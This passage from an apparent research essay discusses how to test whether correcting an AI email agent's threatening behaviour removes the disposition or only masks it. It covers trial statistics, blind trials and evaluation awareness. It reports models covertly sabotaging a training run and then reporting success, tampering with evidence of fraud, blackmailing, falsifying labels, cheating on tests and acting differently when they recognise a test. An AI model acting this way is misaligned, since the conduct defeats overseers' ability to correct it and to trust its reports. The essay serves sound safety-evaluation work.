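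If the second team succeeds, the first team repeats the exercise with the correction method it plans to use. The second team should still be able to tell the corrected copies from the clean ones if the method only masks the unsafe disposition, but not if it removes it. The result may not carry over to the email agent, whose threats weren't planted.

The company can also run the relearning test described earlier on spare copies of the corrected agent and the comparison model. This test measures what later training could bring back, not how the agent behaves now, so it matters most if the company plans to keep training the model or publish its parameters.

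### How many runs are enough

If an agent fails with probability p in each of n independent trials, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which this chance falls to 5%. Since ln 0.05 is about −3, the bound is roughly 3/n. After 100 trials without a failure, the true rate could still be about 3%, and after 1,000, about 0.3%.

Turning the formula around gives the number of trials needed for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure:

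n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p).

After benign training, the failure rate was still 0.41% when the prompt evoked coding. At that rate, a developer would need about 730 trials for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure, and 100 trials would give only a 34% chance.

| True failure rate | Trials for a 95% chance of seeing a failure | Chance of at least one failure in 1,000 tasks | Expected failures in 100,000 tasks |
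|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 300 | over 99.9% | 1,000 |
| 0.41% | 730 | 98% | 410 |
| 0.1% | 3,000 | 63% | 100 |
| 0.01% | 30,000 | 10% | 10 |

An agent that handles 100,000 tasks a day would fail about 410 times a day at the second rate. To show with 95% confidence that it fails less than once a day on average, the developers would need about 300,000 trials without a failure. These figures assume that the test tasks resemble the agent's daily work. If the tests are deliberately provocative, the agent will probably fail less often in daily use.

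Low rates like these occur in real tests. Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, had GPT-6 Astra label data in a simulated study of AI welfare. OpenAI reports that Astra falsified labels in 17 of 10,000 runs. A test of 100 runs would have had about a 16% chance of catching this. GPT-5.6 Sol did it in 36 of 100 runs, so a handful of runs would have been enough to catch it.

Repeating a few scenarios many times doesn't produce independent trials. If an agent passes 10 scenarios 100 times each, the 3/n rule seems to cap its failure rate at 0.3%. But if its behavior depends mostly on the scenario, the sample is closer to 10 than to 1,000, and the agent might fail in as many as 26% of similar scenarios. In one of Vaid's experiments, cheating spread to 30% of agents on one programming problem, while all 3,055 agents followed the rule on a second problem. Developers should put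 more of their budget into new scenarios than into repetitions. Failures within a single run aren't independent either, so 45 threats in one long run count as one failed run.

Showing removal also requires comparing the model with another, which can take far more runs. To distinguish a 30% rate from a 1% rate with 80% power at the 5% significance level, developers need about 20 runs per model. To distinguish 2% from 1%, they need about 2,300. A disposition that survives almost intact in some set of states therefore takes few runs to detect once somebody tests those states, while a small remainder spread over many states takes many more. Failing to find a significant difference does not show that two models are equally safe, so developers should decide in advance how large a difference they would tolerate. They should also fix the number of runs and the definition of an unsafe action beforehand,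 as Vaid did for each experiment.

### Searching for new failures

Secret scenarios still cover only what their writers thought of, so developers should also search more freely for failures. In summer 2026, Lynch and colleagues ran such a search for Anthropic on 14 models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI. They invented workplaces where a failure would plausibly do harm, simulated them with Petri, an automated auditing tool, and read the transcripts. They then ran most of the scenarios they found 20 times per model.

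In one scenario, an agent at an AI company objects to a training run that would remove a model's internal representations of introspection. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro replaced a file so that the training would have no effect, then reported that everything had gone well. It interfered in 19 of 20 runs, covertly in 11 of them. Kimi K2.6 interfered covertly once. The ten other models tested never interfered covertly in 200 runs, although they sometimes openly blocked or changed the job without permission.

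In another scenario, the founder of a failing startup asks an agent to tidy up records that reveal a suspicious $35,000 payment to himself. DeepSeek V4 altered the evidence in all 20 runs and GPT-5.5 in 13, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 never did. In a third scenario, after managers dismissed Claude Opus 4.5's concern about a misleading safety result, the model gave a hesitant employee evidence and helped her word a question to outside researchers. Models rarely sent confidential information out of the company themselves, doing so in at most 3 of 20 runs.

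The fourth failure is in how tests are scored. Claude models judged whether an agent had followed its instructions in 18 transcripts where it had refused on ethical grounds. Claude Mythos Preview gave the wrong label 85.6% of the time when the prompt said that a "non-compliant" label would be used to train such refusals away, compared with 16.7% when the prompt said that "compliant" labels would be used for this. A stricter definition of compliance reduced the first figure to 6.7%, but the model then usually gave no valid label. Developers who use a model to score their tests should therefore not tell it what the scores are for, and people should check a sample of its judgments.

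Claude Opus 4.5 never blackmails anyone in Anthropic's original test, but it did coach an employee to go around her managers. A clean score on a familiar test is therefore weak evidence of how a model will behave in other situations. The coaching doesn't prove that Anthropic's training only masked the tendency to blackmail, because it may come from a different disposition, and the search that found it did not compare models from before and after a correction.

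The rates also can't be used to rank the models. Lynch and colleagues developed each scenario by trying it on particular models, so the others may have looked better only because the scenarios weren't tailored to them. A model with no failures in 20 runs could still have a failure rate as high as 14%.

### What testing an agent alone can miss

All the designs so far test one agent at a time, but companies increasingly have agents build on one another's work. Vaid studied what happens when an agent sees a teammate cheat. The agents worked on programming problems where one of the visible tests had the wrong expected answer, so correct code failed it. Their instructions were not to write code aimed at particular tests, and to stop and report any task they couldn't complete.

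Agents running OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna cheated 7% of the time when working alone. In teams, they could open a file showing what their teammates had submitted and whether the system had accepted it. Of the agents who saw an accepted cheat there, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. The model and the rule against cheating were the same throughout.

An accepted cheat gives the next agent both permission to cheat and a method. To separate their effects, Vaid kept the cheat and added a line saying that an audit had reversed its acceptance. Copying fell from 96% to 68%, so permission mattered, but most agents still copied the cheat. Permission also had an effect when there was no cheat to copy, as 30 of 68 agents working alone cheated after reading that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests.

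Cheating could continue after the bad example was gone. Among agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again on a new problem with an empty file in the same conversation, compared with 32% of agents whose first file had also been empty. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the difference nearly disappeared (39% against 32%). Claude Opus 5.5, however, reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat.

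Vaid's results show that an agent's low failure rate when working alone may not hold in a team. They are not evidence that fine-tuning masks behavior, because Vaid didn't correct any of these models. To test for masking, the email agent's developers could add a shared log in which another agent gets an invoice paid by hinting at a scandal and a supervisor marks the case as resolved. The controls would be a log with only honest messages and one in which the supervisor rejects the hint. If the corrected agent goes back to making threats after reading the first log and the comparison model doesn't, the correction had only masked the disposition.

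### When the agent recognizes a test

Evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognize that it is being tested, could undermine any of these designs. If the corrected agent behaves well only because it suspects a test, its good results won't carry over to real work.

Current models are good at recognizing tests. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) asked 12 models to tell transcripts of evaluations from those of real use. The four open models scored between 0.78 and 0.81, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, and the leading commercial models also scored well above chance. Apollo found that GPT-6 Astra mentioned being tested in 41.1% of samples at one high reasoning setting and in 50.6% at the highest. Because of this and the short testing period, Apollo did not consider Astra's low rate of misbehavior substantial evidence about its alignment. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) mentions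 an outside evaluator that declined to assess another model's alignment for the same reason.

A model that recognizes a test doesn't always behave differently. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that the ability to recognize a test and the ability to act on that recognition vary independently. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) summarizes research with mixed results. In one study, strengthening or weakening models' awareness of a test changed their safety-related behavior, but the size and direction of the change differed between models. In another, adding or removing remarks about being tested had at most a small effect on the answers of open reasoning models.

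Awareness of being tested may affect Anthropic's newest models more than its earlier ones. According to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), Anthropic found internal signs that this awareness had shaped a concrete choice in 43% of its audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. But cheema objects that Anthropic did not report how large the effect was or whether it made the model safer.

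An informal experiment measured the effect more directly for a related model. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, took a task on which Claude Fable 5.2 often cheated and added one sentence saying that the environment was part of a benchmark. The cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, but for Fable 5.1 it fell only from 57% to 53%. The author calls the result very tentative, and it comes from a single environment.

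Lynch and colleagues report that Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on synthetic honeypots, never resorted to blackmail in the blackmail scenario. When researchers suppressed its internal representations of being tested, it blackmailed in about 7% of runs. One would expect this if the training had partly taught the model to behave well in tests. As with other interventions on activations, the result would be more convincing if researchers had made the same change to a comparison model.

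The email agent's developers can measure this effect by running three matched versions of each scenario: one with a sentence saying that it is a test, one without that sentence, and one inside a copy of a real past conversation. If recognizing tests is masking the disposition, the agent should make threats more often as the scenarios become more realistic, while the comparison model's rate should stay about the same.

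Discarding runs in which the agent mentions a test is a weaker check, because a model can recognize a test without saying so. In its simulation of coding work, OpenAI compared GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol only on tasks where neither had mentioned a test. Astra still received 57% fewer serious flags, so runs with such remarks don't account for its advantage, but unspoken recognition of the tests still could.

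### Reading the results together

In the table, "old" is the email agent before correction, "corrected" is the same agent after correction, and "comparison" is the model that doesn't make threats.

| Pattern of results | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| Corrected is safe on held-out demonstrations, with no other tests | Suppression in the demonstrated states; removal and masking both remain possible |
| Old is also safe in the test | The test can't show whether the correction worked |
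| Corrected matches comparison from a fresh start but resembles old in old's quarrels | Masking; long runs show how often it matters in use |
| A cue, history or shared log makes corrected unsafe but not comparison | Masking in those states |
| The same cue, history or log makes both equally unsafe | The input explains the behavior; no evidence of masking |
| Threats fall in familiar scenarios but hardly at all in secret ones | The demonstrations taught a narrow rule |
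| Corrected makes more threats as tests become more realistic, and comparison doesn't | Recognition of tests is masking the disposition |
| Corrected matches comparison in every design, old does not, and the same tests caught masked flaws in blind trials | Removal over the tested range, within the limits set by the number of runs |
| The same, but threats return unusually fast in relearning | Removal in behavior over the tested range, but probably not inside the model |
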